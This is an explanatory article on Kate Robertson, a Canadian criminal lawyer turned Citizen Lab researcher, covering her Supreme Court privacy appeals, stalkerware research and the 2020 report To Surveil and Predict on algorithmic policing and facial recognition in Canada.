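# Kate Robertson: criminal lawyer and Citizen Lab researcher on algorithmic policing

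## What legal career led Kate Robertson to the Citizen Lab?

Kate Robertson is a Canadian lawyer and a senior research associate at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance, security and human rights. Her best-known work in debates on artificial intelligence is *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), written with Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song. It covers algorithmic policing in Canada, meaning police use of software that automates surveillance or draws inferences about crime from large amounts of data. Before she turned to that subject, Robertson worked in the criminal courts, first as a prosecutor and then as a defence lawyer.

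The Citizen Lab belongs to the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy, and the political scientist Ronald Deibert directs it. Its researchers combine methods from political science, law, computer science and area studies to investigate digital espionage against civil society, document internet filtering and analyse the privacy and security of popular apps. According to her Citizen Lab biography, *Kate Robertson*, Robertson works on technology law and policy, particularly how corporations and state agencies are held accountable for their use of personal data.

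### Education and criminal practice

Robertson received her J.D. (law degree) from the University of Toronto in 2013 and joined the Ontario bar in 2014, according to *Kate Robertson*, her entry in Best Lawyers, a directory that selects lawyers by surveying their peers. She also clerked for Justice Rosalie Silberman Abella of the Supreme Court of Canada. Clerks are lawyers or recent law graduates who help a judge research and prepare cases, usually for about a year. Her published biographies don't give dates for the clerkship. Canadian graduates often clerk before their call to the bar, so she may have done so before or after joining it in 2014.

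Robertson began her career as a provincial Crown prosecutor in Ontario, conducting criminal cases on behalf of the state. She then joined Markson Law, a criminal defence firm in Toronto. Her author's note in the 2020 study says she handled trials and appeals, covering white-collar crime, sexual offences, and "computer-based investigations and crime". In computer-based cases, the defence often has to ask how the police obtained the data, whether they needed a judge's permission, and what should happen to the evidence if they did not have it. All of these questions came up in one of the two Supreme Court appeals she worked on in 2018.

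### Two privacy appeals

The appeals, *R v Jarvis* and *R v Mills*, came before the court five weeks apart, and both depended on whether someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Courts usually use that phrase when applying the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that limits what the state, including the police, may do. Section 8 of the Charter protects everyone against unreasonable search or seizure. To decide whether a police technique counts as a search, Canadian courts ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually have expected privacy, and that expectation must be one that society would regard as reasonable. If a court finds no such expectation, section 8 does not apply and so does not require the police to get a warrant.

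Robertson acted each time for an intervener, an organisation that is not a party to a case but has the court's permission to present an argument. Each of her clients could file only ten pages and speak for only five minutes, and neither could raise new issues or add evidence.

*Jarvis* was a prosecution of a private individual and involved no complaint about the police. Ryan Jarvis, a high school teacher in Ontario, had used a camera hidden in a pen to film female students in classrooms, hallways and other common areas, often focusing on their chests. The Crown charged him with voyeurism. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to secretly observe or record someone for a sexual purpose, but only if that person is in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy.

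The trial judge acquitted him in 2015, accepting that the students could expect privacy but finding a reasonable doubt about the sexual purpose. In 2017 a majority of the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the acquittal because, although it found the sexual purpose proven, it held that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy. One appeal judge dissented, which gave the Crown an automatic right to appeal to the Supreme Court. The only question left was whether students can reasonably expect not to be secretly filmed in this way in the shared spaces of their school.

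Robertson appeared for the Criminal Lawyers' Association, a body of Ontario defence lawyers, in the Supreme Court of Canada case *Her Majesty the Queen v. Ryan Jarvis*. She appeared with Matthew Gourlay of the Toronto firm Henein Hutchison, whom the docket lists as the one who would speak at the hearing on 20 April 2018. The association had applied late and needed an extension of time to take part. The docket page has no written arguments from the appeal, and the court's summary doesn't give the association's position, so these sources don't show which result Gourlay and Robertson asked for.

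On 14 February 2019 all nine judges found Jarvis guilty. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), the majority looked at the whole situation instead of the location alone. Relevant facts included how Jarvis filmed, the school board's policy against it, and the trust between teacher and student. The majority also considered that he had recorded the students and not merely watched them, because a recording is permanent, shows more detail and is easy to share. It drew on Charter cases about privacy, and three judges objected to this but agreed with the result. The majority also rejected the idea that people lose their claim to privacy because technology has made it easier to invade.

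*Mills* did concern the police. In 2012 an officer in Newfoundland posed as a 14-year-old girl named "Leann" on Facebook and Hotmail. Sean Mills, who was 32 but claimed to be 23, wrote to her over two months, sent sexually explicit messages and arranged a meeting in a park, where police arrested him. The officer had saved the conversations with a screen-capture program, without a judge's authorization. Mills argued that this breached section 8 and that the court should exclude the messages.

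The trial judge partly agreed with him, finding that the officer could pose as Leann and receive what Mills sent her, but needed prior authorisation to capture the exchange with software. The judge nonetheless admitted the evidence and convicted Mills on one count of luring. The provincial Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and ruled that the police had not needed authorisation.

Robertson appeared at the Supreme Court hearing on 25 May 2018 with Jill Presser, a Toronto lawyer, for the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the University of Ottawa. Her co-counsel was again due to speak, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Sean Patrick Mills v. Her Majesty the Queen*. Presser later described the clinic's case to MobileSyrup, a technology news site. CIPPIC argued that people should be able to expect privacy in one-to-one electronic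 conversations, because these can reveal core biographical information even between people who have never met. It also argued that the law should treat text and speech alike. Police need a wiretap authorisation to record a live voice conversation, and Presser saw no reason for a lower standard when the conversation is typed.

All seven judges dismissed the appeal on 18 April 2019, but they wrote four sets of reasons, and the Supreme Court of Canada's full judgment, *R. v. Mills* (2019), shows how far apart they were:

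- Justice Russell Brown, with Justices Abella and Gascon, held that adults cannot reasonably expect privacy online with children they do not know. The police could be certain that Leann was a stranger to Mills because they had made her up.
- Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, with Chief Justice Wagner, held that people cannot expect to keep their words private from the person they are writing to, even if that person turns out to be an undercover officer. A screenshot only copies a written record that already exists.
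- Justice Michael Moldaver accepted both lines of reasoning.
- Justice Sheilah Martin found that the police had breached section 8, but would have admitted the evidence anyway.

Martin started from *R v Duarte*, a 1990 decision that required the state to get authorisation before secretly recording a conversation in which its own agent takes part. Written messages leave a permanent record, so an officer can now obtain one simply by joining the conversation. Martin did not think this change in how people communicate should remove the safeguard. She added that in-person undercover work takes too many officers to reach the public at large, while electronic tools and believable false identities make mass surveillance possible.

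Martin's reasons were the closest to CIPPIC's argument, but no other judge joined them. Presser was still fairly hopeful, because Brown had tied his reasons so closely to the facts. Karakatsanis's reasoning worried her more, and she thought it would have "a very chilling effect" on electronic communication if it became the law. Rosellen Sullivan, who represented Mills, was less comfortable even with Brown's approach. She told Canadian Lawyer, in *No expectation of privacy in child-luring cases on the Internet, SCC rules*, that the court had made an exception based on the nature of a relationship, a type of analysis it had previously called inappropriate. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, another intervener, preferred Martin's framing of the question as whether the state may acquire people's private electronic communications at its sole discretion. The vote count supports Presser's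 reading. Moldaver agreed with both Brown and Karakatsanis, which gave Brown's reasons the support of four of the seven judges and Karakatsanis's three, and the Supreme Court of Canada's short summary, *R. v. Mills* (2019), treats Brown's as the majority.

The Kate Robertson in the *Mills* docket is certainly the later Citizen Lab researcher, since the judgment lists Markson Law among CIPPIC's solicitors. The *Jarvis* docket gives only the address of Gourlay's firm, so the match there rests on the name, the date and her official biography, which mentions that she represented several "public interest organizations" in digital rights cases before the Supreme Court. The biography does not name the cases, and no cases besides these two have turned up. Markson Law says on an undated page that she has argued at every level of court, including the Supreme Court. Someone else spoke in both 2018 appeals,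 so either she spoke in another case or the firm was using "argued" loosely.

### Stalkerware

Robertson's earliest dated publication for the Citizen Lab, *Installing Fear* (Khoo, Robertson and Deibert, 2019), came out eight weeks after the *Mills* judgment. It examines the Canadian law on stalkerware, which is spyware that one person puts on another's phone, often a partner's or former partner's, to monitor them. It can give that person remote access to messages, calls, photographs, passwords and location. Canadian courts, legislators and regulators had not yet looked closely at whether it was legal to make, sell or use stalkerware.

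The authors examined everyone involved, from the developer to the app store to the person who installs the software. They concluded that buying or selling spyware that is primarily useful for secretly intercepting private communications is likely a crime in Canada. Operators could also be sued, for example for invasion of privacy or intentional infliction of mental suffering. Federal privacy law would probably make the vendors' business unlawful as well, but the authors identified three exceptions vendors might use to escape it and asked the Privacy Commissioner or legislators to close them. They also recommended that app stores rewrite their rules to expressly protect the person whose data the app collects, because a rule that protects the "user" can end up protecting the person who is spying.

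Many of these apps are advertised for purposes that sound legitimate, such as keeping track of children or employees. Khoo and colleagues questioned whether even those uses were as legitimate as vendors suggested. But their main finding was that few cases of spyware in intimate relationships had reached Canadian courts, even though the law already covered most of the conduct.

Robertson discussed that gap in an interview with The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast, in the week of publication. She had found no criminal case about the use, development or sale of this type of spyware. Support workers had told researchers that victims sometimes took such complaints to the police, but she said "we just don't know" what happened to the complaints afterwards.

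In the same interview, she recalled that when she was a prosecutor, abuse through technology sometimes came up in cases about assault or threats. The prosecution would present it to the court as an aggravating fact, one that makes the offence more serious, but it did not usually lead to a separate charge. She contrasted this with the sharing of intimate images without consent, where Parliament had created a specific offence and many prosecutions had followed.

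### From practice to research

That recollection is the closest thing to an explanation of her move, as Robertson does not appear to have said publicly why she took up research. The sequence of her work suggests a gradual shift. She was both a research fellow at the Citizen Lab and a defence lawyer at Markson Law in June 2019 and in September 2020. Her legal and research contacts also overlapped. Tamir Israel, who was CIPPIC's agent in *Mills*, reviewed *Installing Fear* before publication. In March 2019 the Criminal Lawyers' Association, her client in *Jarvis*, helped the Citizen Lab host a symposium on automated decisions in criminal justice.

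It is unclear when Robertson joined the Citizen Lab. Participants at a Citizen Lab workshop discussed early versions of the stalkerware research in 2018, but another lawyer, Lex Gill, led the project in its initial stages, so Robertson may not have been there yet. More recently, she told the CBC, in a comment quoted on the Citizen Lab's news page, that she had studied algorithmic policing for "nearly a decade". That would mean she began in the second half of the 2010s, perhaps before she had any formal post. It is also unclear when she was promoted. The speaker page *Kate Robertson* at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives her senior title next to talks from 2023 and 2024, but such pages often show a person's current job rather than the one they held at the time of a talk.

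Sources also disagree about whether she still practises. Best Lawyers recognises her for criminal defence in its 2027 edition and lists her at Markson Law, whose undated page also describes her practice in the present tense. The Citizen Lab calls her work as a criminal lawyer "former experience". Its account deserves more weight because it is her employer and its page lists a publication from June 2026, whereas a directory can easily repeat an outdated affiliation. If the Citizen Lab is right, she left practice after September 2020.

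## How was the 2020 report on algorithmic policing made, and what did it find?

The Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program (IHRP) at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law published *To Surveil and Predict* on 1 September 2020. Part 4 sets out what the authors could establish about police technology in Canada and takes up 33 pages. The legal analysis based on those findings takes up about 80 pages.

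### The authors

Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, had been a research fellow at the Citizen Lab since 2018. She had a master's degree in law and technology from the University of Ottawa and had worked as junior counsel at CIPPIC, the clinic that Robertson represented in *Mills*. From 2021 to 2024 she was at the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law in Washington, where she led its work on algorithmic discrimination and worker surveillance, according to her Citizen Lab biography, *Cynthia Khoo*. She helped organise the center's 2022 conference on the monitoring and criminalisation of abortion, according to Lancaster House, a labour law publisher. Her author page at the magazine Policy Options, *Cynthia Khoo*, lists her current posts as lawyer at Tekhnos Law and senior fellow at the Citizen Lab.

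Yolanda Song was a civil litigator at the Toronto firm Stevenson Whelton, where her practice included government litigation and constitutional law. She had held a research fellowship at the IHRP and stayed on as a pro bono research associate. She later discussed the report's findings in a podcast episode, *Algorithmic Policing in Canada*, listed by BaladoQuébec. No other account of her later career has turned up.

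Song and Khoo collected the primary data, and the footnotes name one or both of them as the interviewers. Robertson, Song and Khoo all did research and wrote the text, but they do not say who drafted which chapter. Robertson was the only criminal lawyer among the three, so she probably handled questions such as when the police need a warrant. Ronald Deibert supervised the work, and ten outside experts reviewed it, among them Jill Presser and Tamir Israel, who had both worked on CIPPIC's side of the *Mills* appeal.

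### Gathering the evidence

Some of the material was already public: police board reports, minutes, procurement notices, slide decks, press coverage and records others had obtained from the government.

To get more, the authors filed freedom-of-information requests in November 2018. Canadian law entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. The requests went to 24 bodies:

- ten police services: Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa, Saskatoon, Toronto, Vancouver, Durham, Hamilton, London and Peel
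- seven ministries in Alberta, British Columbia, Ontario and Saskatchewan
- seven federal departments and agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force

Each body received the same letter asking for all records from January 2013 to 1 November 2018 that mentioned any of a long list of terms, including machine learning, facial recognition and predictive policing. Nearly every request led to negotiations. Officials tried to narrow the scope or quoted fees that the authors called exorbitant, though they paid some of the smaller fees. Several requests were still open when the study came out almost two years later.

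By 27 September 2020 the Citizen Lab had posted records from ten of the 24 bodies, some of which had arrived too late to use. The records from two of the ten, the federal departments of justice and public safety, were copies of what the government had already released to someone else. Nothing had come from the six police services and two ministries the authors had written to in Ontario.

Several bodies refused by claiming privilege. The authors suspected that some were relying on investigative privilege, which lets the police keep a technique confidential if it is not publicly known and disclosing it could help offenders defeat an investigation. The police must justify such a claim case by case. The authors did not have time to appeal to the information and privacy commissioners, so these claims went untested.

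A request could miss a lot, as happened in Toronto. The city's police bought a facial recognition system in March 2018 for $451,718. The authors' request covered both the subject and the period, but the force disclosed nothing about the purchase, which became public only in May 2019. Robertson told VICE that "we know far too little" about which algorithmic tools the police deploy and how they use them.

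The authors also held eight formal interviews with nine people. Four worked in law enforcement, and the other five were lawyers, human rights or racial justice advocates, or community service providers. The five included the journalist and activist Desmond Cole and Jonathan Rudin of Aboriginal Legal Services. The authors interviewed only professionals and recognised experts because they felt they could not responsibly consult vulnerable people on a project of this size. Several interviewees doubted that the technology would help the communities they worked with. A researcher at a Toronto community organisation had "never seen a dot map in my life for intimate partner violence", and said few community service providers knew much about such tools.

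More than 60 people attended the March 2019 symposium on automated decisions. Its hosts also included the IHRP and the Law Commission of Ontario. The event was closed, and participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The discussions informed parts of the report's analysis, but readers cannot trace any point to a speaker.

### Three categories of technology

Robertson and colleagues divided algorithmic policing into three categories:

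- **Location-focused** systems search past police data for patterns in order to forecast where and when crimes might happen.
- **Person-focused** systems try to identify people who are likely to be involved in crime, or to estimate the risk that a particular person poses.
- **Algorithmic surveillance** automates the collection and processing of data without necessarily making a forecast. Examples are licence plate readers, facial recognition, social media monitoring and software that maps people's social networks.

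Location-focused and person-focused systems together make up predictive policing. The authors considered that term misleading, since the software produces generalised statistical guesses.

The researchers found examples in all three categories, but several forces owned software with forecasting features they did not use. The table lists the main examples by their status in September 2020. It draws on the full study and a fact sheet that Robertson and colleagues issued four weeks later.

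| Status | Predictive policing | Algorithmic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Vancouver: GeoDASH | Calgary and Toronto: facial recognition on mug shots; Calgary: social network analysis; RCMP: social media monitoring; seven provinces: licence plate readers |
| In development | Saskatchewan: model of which young people may go missing | Ottawa: analytics for its police operations centre (according to press reports) |
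| Available, but not used to forecast | Calgary: Palantir Gotham; Toronto: IBM analytics software | |
| Tested, suspended or dropped | Edmonton: a past location-focused experiment | RCMP and nine other forces: Clearview AI; Ottawa: facial recognition pilot; Calgary and Toronto: Media Sonar, a social media monitoring tool |
| Planned or under study | Ontario: risk scores for bail decisions | Edmonton, York and Peel: facial recognition; RCMP: broader social media monitoring |

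A force missing from the table may still have had such tools. The authors gave the same warning about their own chart, where a cross could simply mean that they had found no definite evidence.

Calgary's police bought a licence for software from the American company Palantir in 2012 for $1.4 million. They used it to link their internal records, including information about victims and witnesses, but told the authors that they did not use it to make predictions. Even without predictions, there were concerns about the system. A draft privacy assessment from 2014 warned that it could falsely associate innocent people with criminal organisations. A body meant to oversee data quality and privacy was not operating when the authors asked about it in 2019.

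*Algorithmic Policing in Canada Explained* (2020), the Citizen Lab's guide to the findings, concluded that Canadian police had been cautious about prediction but had shown too little regard for human rights when adopting surveillance tools, especially facial recognition.

### Vancouver's burglary forecasts

GeoDASH, the Vancouver Police Department's system for forecasting break-ins, was the first of its kind in Canada. Police staff built it with academic researchers and a mapping company, Latitude Geographics. They tested it on residential break-ins from April to September 2016, and the department adopted it for routine use in 2017.

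The software learns from the type, coordinates, date and time of each past crime, as did PredPol, a well-known American product. Once a day, GeoDASH produces six forecasts for every two-hour window in the next 24 hours, 72 in all. Each forecast marks a square on the map where a break-in is most likely. In each window, three squares are 100 metres across and three are 500.

The department then sends uniformed officers in marked cars to patrol those squares and deter burglars. According to an internal document the authors obtained, officers also watch laneways, look for suspicious activity and try to identify known offenders entering the area. The department may also alert neighbourhood watch groups.

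Ryan Prox, the special constable in charge of the crime analytics unit, described several safeguards. The system learns only from crimes reported by the public, which he put at about 90% of property crime data. It leaves out incidents officers came across themselves, so that their choices about where to patrol do not shape the forecasts. If a forecast falls in the Downtown Eastside, where the department was concerned about over-policing, the software replaces it with the next most likely location elsewhere. The unit also checks whether officers are going to particular neighbourhoods too often, and meets community policing staff every three or four months.

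Prox said that officers learn in training not to treat a forecast as grounds for a street check, in which police stop someone and ask for identification. During the pilot, the department tried to measure whether street checks were more common inside the forecast squares, but there were too few checks to tell. The department itself also looked for over-policing and had found none. Almost everything known about the safeguards comes from this one interview with the official who ran the programme.

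### Saskatchewan's missing persons model

Prox rejected person-focused crime forecasting as "too high risk". The Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab used data about individuals, but its first project was to identify children and young people at risk of going missing. The Saskatoon Police Service, the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government set up the lab at Saskatoon police headquarters in November 2015.

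Its researchers looked for risk factors and patterns of behaviour in past cases of missing youth. They planned to share the finished model with social services, so that someone could step in before a child disappeared. Some agencies had already tried the model on their own data and reported back, so they did not have to hand their files to the police. As of February 2020, as far as the authors knew, the lab had used data only from the Saskatoon police. Under an agreement, the lab was to receive records from every municipal force in the province and from the RCMP there, and it hoped to add social media data later.

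The project grew out of Saskatchewan's "Hub model", in which police, schools, health workers and other services meet to discuss people they consider at risk and quickly arrange help. The lab wanted to spot problems before a case reached a meeting. It built its software in-house so that it could keep control of it and open it to independent review.

The lab also intended to move on to subjects such as repeat and violent offenders, domestic violence, and people with mental illness who had come into conflict with the law. That would bring it closer to the American systems that Prox objected to. Police in Chicago, for example, scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They stopped in January 2020, partly because the model was unreliable. The fact sheet has an unqualified "Yes" for person-focused technology in Saskatoon, but the lab's representative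 had told the authors in July 2019 that the project was still at an early stage.

### Faces and social media

Facial recognition software converts features of a face, such as the distance between the eyes, into a mathematical representation and compares it with others in a database. The Calgary and Toronto police used it to search their mug shots for matches to photographs or drawings of unknown people. Mug shot databases can include people who have not been convicted, because the law allows police to photograph anyone charged with an indictable (more serious) offence. Both forces said they treated a match only as a lead, and neither sought a judge's authorisation before searching.

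Clearview AI, an American company, offered a much larger pool of faces, with about three billion images copied from the internet. Several Canadian forces denied using it, then discovered that individual officers had used it. The RCMP signed a contract with the company and, according to the news site The Tyee, denied three months later that it was using facial recognition on Canadians. Clearview withdrew from Canada in July 2020 and suspended the RCMP's contract indefinitely.

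The RCMP also monitored social media under the name Project Wide Awake. It used commercial software to analyse posts during investigations and to look for crimes that might happen in future. The authors classed the project as surveillance, although looking for future crimes is a kind of prediction. In April 2020 the force invited bids for more powerful software that could search social networks, online games and the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach.

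Later evidence supports the concern about secrecy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2024) investigated Project Wide Awake and called for rigorous vetting of such tools and more openness about them. The RCMP did not agree to implement the Office's recommendations.

### Private chat rooms

In the study's most serious allegation, Robertson and her co-authors wrote that the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) and the Waterloo Regional Police Service "may be unlawfully intercepting private communications" with the ICAC Child On-line Protection System (ICACCOPS), software for investigating the sexual exploitation of children.

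They had learned about the software through informal consultations. As they understood it, ICACCOPS scans online chat rooms, keeps them open so that the messages do not disappear, and copies the conversations into a database that police can search. It appeared to have access to password-protected rooms and one-on-one conversations. The OPP may have designed it, though American authorities now ran the database. Both Ontario forces had reportedly used it without a warrant.

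In Canada, police generally need a judge's authorisation to intercept private communications, and intercepting them without lawful authority is a crime. In at least one Ontario prosecution, the Crown reportedly conceded that using ICACCOPS amounted to interception. It planned to argue that the police might not need authorisation because the chats were open to the public, but it dropped the prosecution, so no court decided the question. The authors doubted that this argument could apply to password-protected rooms, citing *Mills* among other cases.

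The authors hedged the claim because their evidence was limited. They did not know how sophisticated the software was, and they noted that how the law applied would depend partly on what the software could do and how police used it. None of the records they received mentioned the OPP using it. They had not sent a request to either force, although they had written to the Ontario ministry responsible for the OPP. A funding application to the US Department of Justice confirmed that ICACCOPS supported investigations of internet chat rooms, but not that it captured private ones.

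Waterloo police responded in a statement to the CBC, which MobileSyrup summarised in *Waterloo police using surveillance tech to monitor online conversations*. The force confirmed that it had started using ICACCOPS ten years earlier and now did so "routinely" to investigate child exploitation and sexual abuse, with the province's support. In MobileSyrup's summary, the force did not say whether it had read private conversations or obtained warrants. No reply from the OPP has turned up.

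## Why did the report call for a moratorium, and how has its case held up?

Robertson and colleagues called for a moratorium, a halt until stated conditions are met, mainly because they doubted that police could draw reliable and unbiased conclusions from their own historical records. They also found that Canadian law lacked clear limits on the new tools. Their legal analysis covers six groups of rights under the Charter and international human rights law. Most of their recommendations to governments rest on the arguments about liberty, equality and privacy.

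### Grounds for a stop

Section 9 of the Charter protects people from arbitrary detention. An officer who wants to hold someone on the street to investigate a crime needs at least reasonable suspicion, and must be able to point to objective facts about that person's characteristics or behaviour. A judge can later decide whether those facts were good enough. Generalised suspicion, such as a belief about an ethnic group or the mere fact that someone was in a certain place, does not count.

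A forecast drawn from past crime data gives a probability for an area or for people who share certain traits, and contains no observation of what the person in front of the officer is doing. The authors concluded that it cannot supply the grounds for a detention or an arrest. If police stop someone they would not have stopped without the forecast, they may have violated the Charter.

If an officer sees a man trying door handles inside one of Vancouver's forecast squares, the officer has a reason to stop him whether or not the software picked that street. If the man is only walking past the houses, the forecast adds nothing about him. The case is harder if he behaves a little oddly and the forecast tips the officer's decision. Courts judge reasonable suspicion on all the circumstances together, so a prosecutor could argue that the forecast is a legitimate one to consider. The report's reasoning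 would count against the stop, but the Supreme Court decisions it relied on did not involve forecasting software.

The authors found no written policy behind Vancouver's training on forecasts and street checks, and they doubted that training would be enough. People tend to defer to a computer's judgment even when they have reason to think it is wrong (automation bias), and attempts to train people out of it have had mixed results in studies.

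This argument rules out only one use of a forecast. Police could still consult it when deciding where to patrol, for example. The report also accepted that some surveillance tools might produce evidence specific enough to support a stop, such as a clear image of a licence plate linked to a suspended licence.

### Records that follow patrols

The equality argument goes further because it concerns the data itself. Section 15 of the Charter prohibits discrimination by the state, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. A neutral-looking practice can violate it by making things worse for an already disadvantaged group.

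Police records partly reflect where officers went and whom they chose to stop. *To Surveil and Predict* cited an Ontario Human Rights Commission report on contact cards, which officers fill in after stopping people. Between 2008 and 2013, Black people were three times more likely to appear in the data than their share of the population would suggest. Software that learns from such records can send police back to the same people and places, where they will create more records.

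In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. The police have 100 patrols and, out of habit, send 60 to North and 40 to South. Each patrol records one offence. North then appears to have 50% more crime than South, although both have the same number of offences.

If the police divide next year's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North gets 60 again, and the imbalance never corrects itself. If they instead move ten patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime, the gap widens:

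| Year | Patrols divided in proportion to records (North, South) | Ten patrols moved to the top district (North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 2 | 60, 40 | 70, 30 |
| 3 | 60, 40 | 80, 20 |

The example assumes that police learn about crime only through patrols, that every patrol finds the same number of offences, and that patrols neither deter crime nor push it elsewhere. It fails if residents report every offence, because the records would then show 100 in each district and patrols would even out the following year.

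Partial reporting also helps. Suppose residents report half the offences in each district, and police detect 60% of the remainder in North and 40% in South, in line with their patrols. North would have 80 recorded offences and South 70. Dividing patrols in proportion to recorded offences would give North about 53 patrols the next year and 51 the year after. But moving ten patrols to the district with more recorded offences would still widen the gap, because North would continue to have the higher count.

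GeoDASH relies on public reports, which largely removes the link between patrols and records. Robertson and colleagues replied that some communities are less likely to call the police, or to have the police take them seriously. If North and South each have 100 offences, and victims report 90 in North but 60 in South, the records again split 60 to 40, and this time South gets too few patrols. Robertson and colleagues count such under-policing as discrimination too, so Vancouver's safeguard addresses only part of their objection.

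Their evidence for the loop came mostly from the United States. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to drug offences in Oakland, California. They found that it would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Critics challenged the study, and Lum and Isaac published a defence. The argument is also easier to make for drug offences, because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. Rashida Richardson, an outside reviewer of the Canadian study, found with two colleagues that at least nine American jurisdictions had probably trained forecasting models on data from periods of unlawful or racially biased policing.

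The report presented strong evidence of biased police records in Canada, but little on what happens when software learns from them. A member of the Calgary police told the researchers that proactive work in an area "will skew the data", because sending officers there leads to more calls. This supports the idea that police deployment can distort the data software learns from, but Calgary was not using its software to make forecasts.

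People would also struggle to prove in court that an algorithm discriminates, since the police and the vendor hold most of the evidence. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa pointed to *Ewert v Canada*, in which the claimant needed 18 years and a dedicated team of lawyers to challenge risk assessment tools developed without Indigenous people in mind. Robertson and her co-authors suggested that lawmakers consider reversing the burden of proof in such cases, so that the state would have to show that its software did not discriminate.

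### Old data, new uses

Section 8 of the Charter, the protection against unreasonable search, usually comes up when police collect information. Robertson and colleagues argued that it should also limit how police use information they already have. Police files cover more than crime, because officers also attend medical emergencies, mental health crises and family disputes. Software can search those files for patterns and infer things that nobody wrote down, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation. The purpose that justified collecting the data may not justify this kind of analysis, so the analysis needs its own justification.

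British Columbia provided a precedent. Police there wanted to use facial recognition to search the public car insurer's photographs of licensed drivers. In 2012 the province's privacy commissioner found that this use broke provincial privacy law because the insurer had not told its customers about it. Police would need a court's authorisation for such searches.

That finding depended on a privacy statute, not the Charter. The Supreme Court has applied section 8 to the later use of seized information, but most of the case law is about collection, and the authors expected courts to face questions about later use more often. They also noted that the Criminal Code regulates forensic DNA analysis but gives no specific guidance on applying facial recognition to photographs the police already hold. Their privacy argument is therefore partly about how the law should change.

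The RCMP held that it could monitor social media because the posts were public. *To Surveil and Predict* countered that people who post publicly do not expect the police to collect their posts systematically. Software that links years of posts can build a detailed picture of someone's life, even though each post may reveal little.

The lab behind Saskatchewan's missing persons model was considering testing its models on artificial data, which would reduce its use of real people's records. The report noted that the lab might still need real records to generate the artificial ones.

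### The recommendations

The authors made 20 recommendations. They also drew up a list of seven priorities, which Robertson and colleagues said governments and police must act on urgently:

1. Governments must halt police use of technology that processes historic mass police data sets until a judicial inquiry has completed a comprehensive review. They must also halt technology that does not meet conditions of reliability, necessity and proportionality.
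2. The federal government should convene the inquiry, which would examine how police might reuse historic data sets in algorithmic tools.
3. Governments must make reliability, necessity and proportionality prerequisites for all algorithmic policing technology, and halt any that falls short.
4. Police must immediately tell the public and privacy commissioners what algorithmic technologies they are using, developing or buying.
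5. Provinces should issue directives on use and procurement. These would require police to assess a tool's impact before developing or using it, report publicly every year, and publish independent reviews and scientific validation before use.
6. Police should prohibit reliance on algorithmic predictions to justify interfering with anyone's liberty. They must also get a judge's authorisation before using algorithmic surveillance at public gatherings or online.
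7. Governments and police must involve outside experts, including people from marginalised communities that the justice system disproportionately affects, when they write rules, assess tools and monitor the results.

Until the inquiry finished, the halt would cover every tool that relied on historic police data, however well it performed. It would presumably have stopped GeoDASH. Other tools would be assessed individually. An independent party would have to verify that the tool was reliable, and police would have to need it for a stated objective after considering alternatives, including not adopting it. Its costs, risks and harms would have to be proportionate to that objective. The report called for the moratorium on tools that had not met these conditions to begin immediately with facial recognition.

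The report does not say how low an error rate would make a tool reliable, which leaves a regulator with a lot of discretion. Its scope is also inconsistent, because the introduction to the recommendations refers to moratoriums on "all algorithmic policing technologies", which is broader than anything in the numbered list. The list is the better guide, since it specifies who should stop doing what, and until when.

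### The comparison with wiretapping

Supporters of these tools often argue that police need them. Stéphane Contré, an AI consultant, told Global News that criminals already use AI for very sophisticated attacks, so police have to keep up and at least understand what the technology can do.

Robertson and colleagues used wiretapping, which is also useful to police, as a model for oversight. Parliament amended the Criminal Code in the 1970s to regulate the interception of private communications, and the public safety minister must report to Parliament each year on its use. They asked Parliament to extend these reporting rules to algorithmic policing and to write specific warrant provisions for it. On this view, Parliament should set the terms on which police may use tools they find useful.

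The comparison with wiretap law is a better argument for regulation than for a moratorium. Wiretap law lets police intercept communications once they have met certain conditions, and a judge can assess the case against a particular suspect. A burglary forecast covers a whole city and names nobody, so a judge would have much less to assess. The case for a complete halt also depends on the report's claim that historic police data may be too biased to use safely under any rules.

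### Edmonton's body cameras

Five years after the study came out, police in Edmonton began a trial of body cameras with facial recognition, the technology its authors had most wanted to stop. The study had quoted a 2018 warning from the American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson that developers were working on such cameras, which could let police identify people on the street and look up their risk scores.

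The trial started on 3 December 2025 and was to run for the rest of the month, according to the Edmonton Police Service's announcement, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers wore facial recognition cameras made by Axon, an American company. No other police force in the world had tested them. The software compared the faces the cameras recorded with police mug shots of people who had either safety flags or cautions from earlier encounters, or outstanding warrants for serious crimes such as murder and robbery.

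Acting Superintendent Kurt Martin put the number of flagged people at 6,341, The Record reported in *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The whole watch list had about 7,000 names, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), so most people seem to have been on it because of a police flag rather than a warrant. This matters for the equality argument because a flag depends much more than a warrant does on officers' earlier decisions about whom to deal with and how.

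Matching ran automatically whenever a camera was actively recording, but officers received no alerts. Specially trained officers reviewed possible matches later. The force said it would delete the still images used for matching and keep the original video under its usual rules. It ran the trial only in daylight because of Edmonton's harsh winters and poor light, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

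The police said the cameras could make officers and the public safer by giving officers more information about the people they meet. They hoped a later version would warn officers responding to a call if high-risk people were nearby. Martin said the technology would not replace human investigative work. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, called Edmonton "a laboratory for this tool" and told the Associated Press that the trial did not surprise him, because airports and other places already use live facial recognition.

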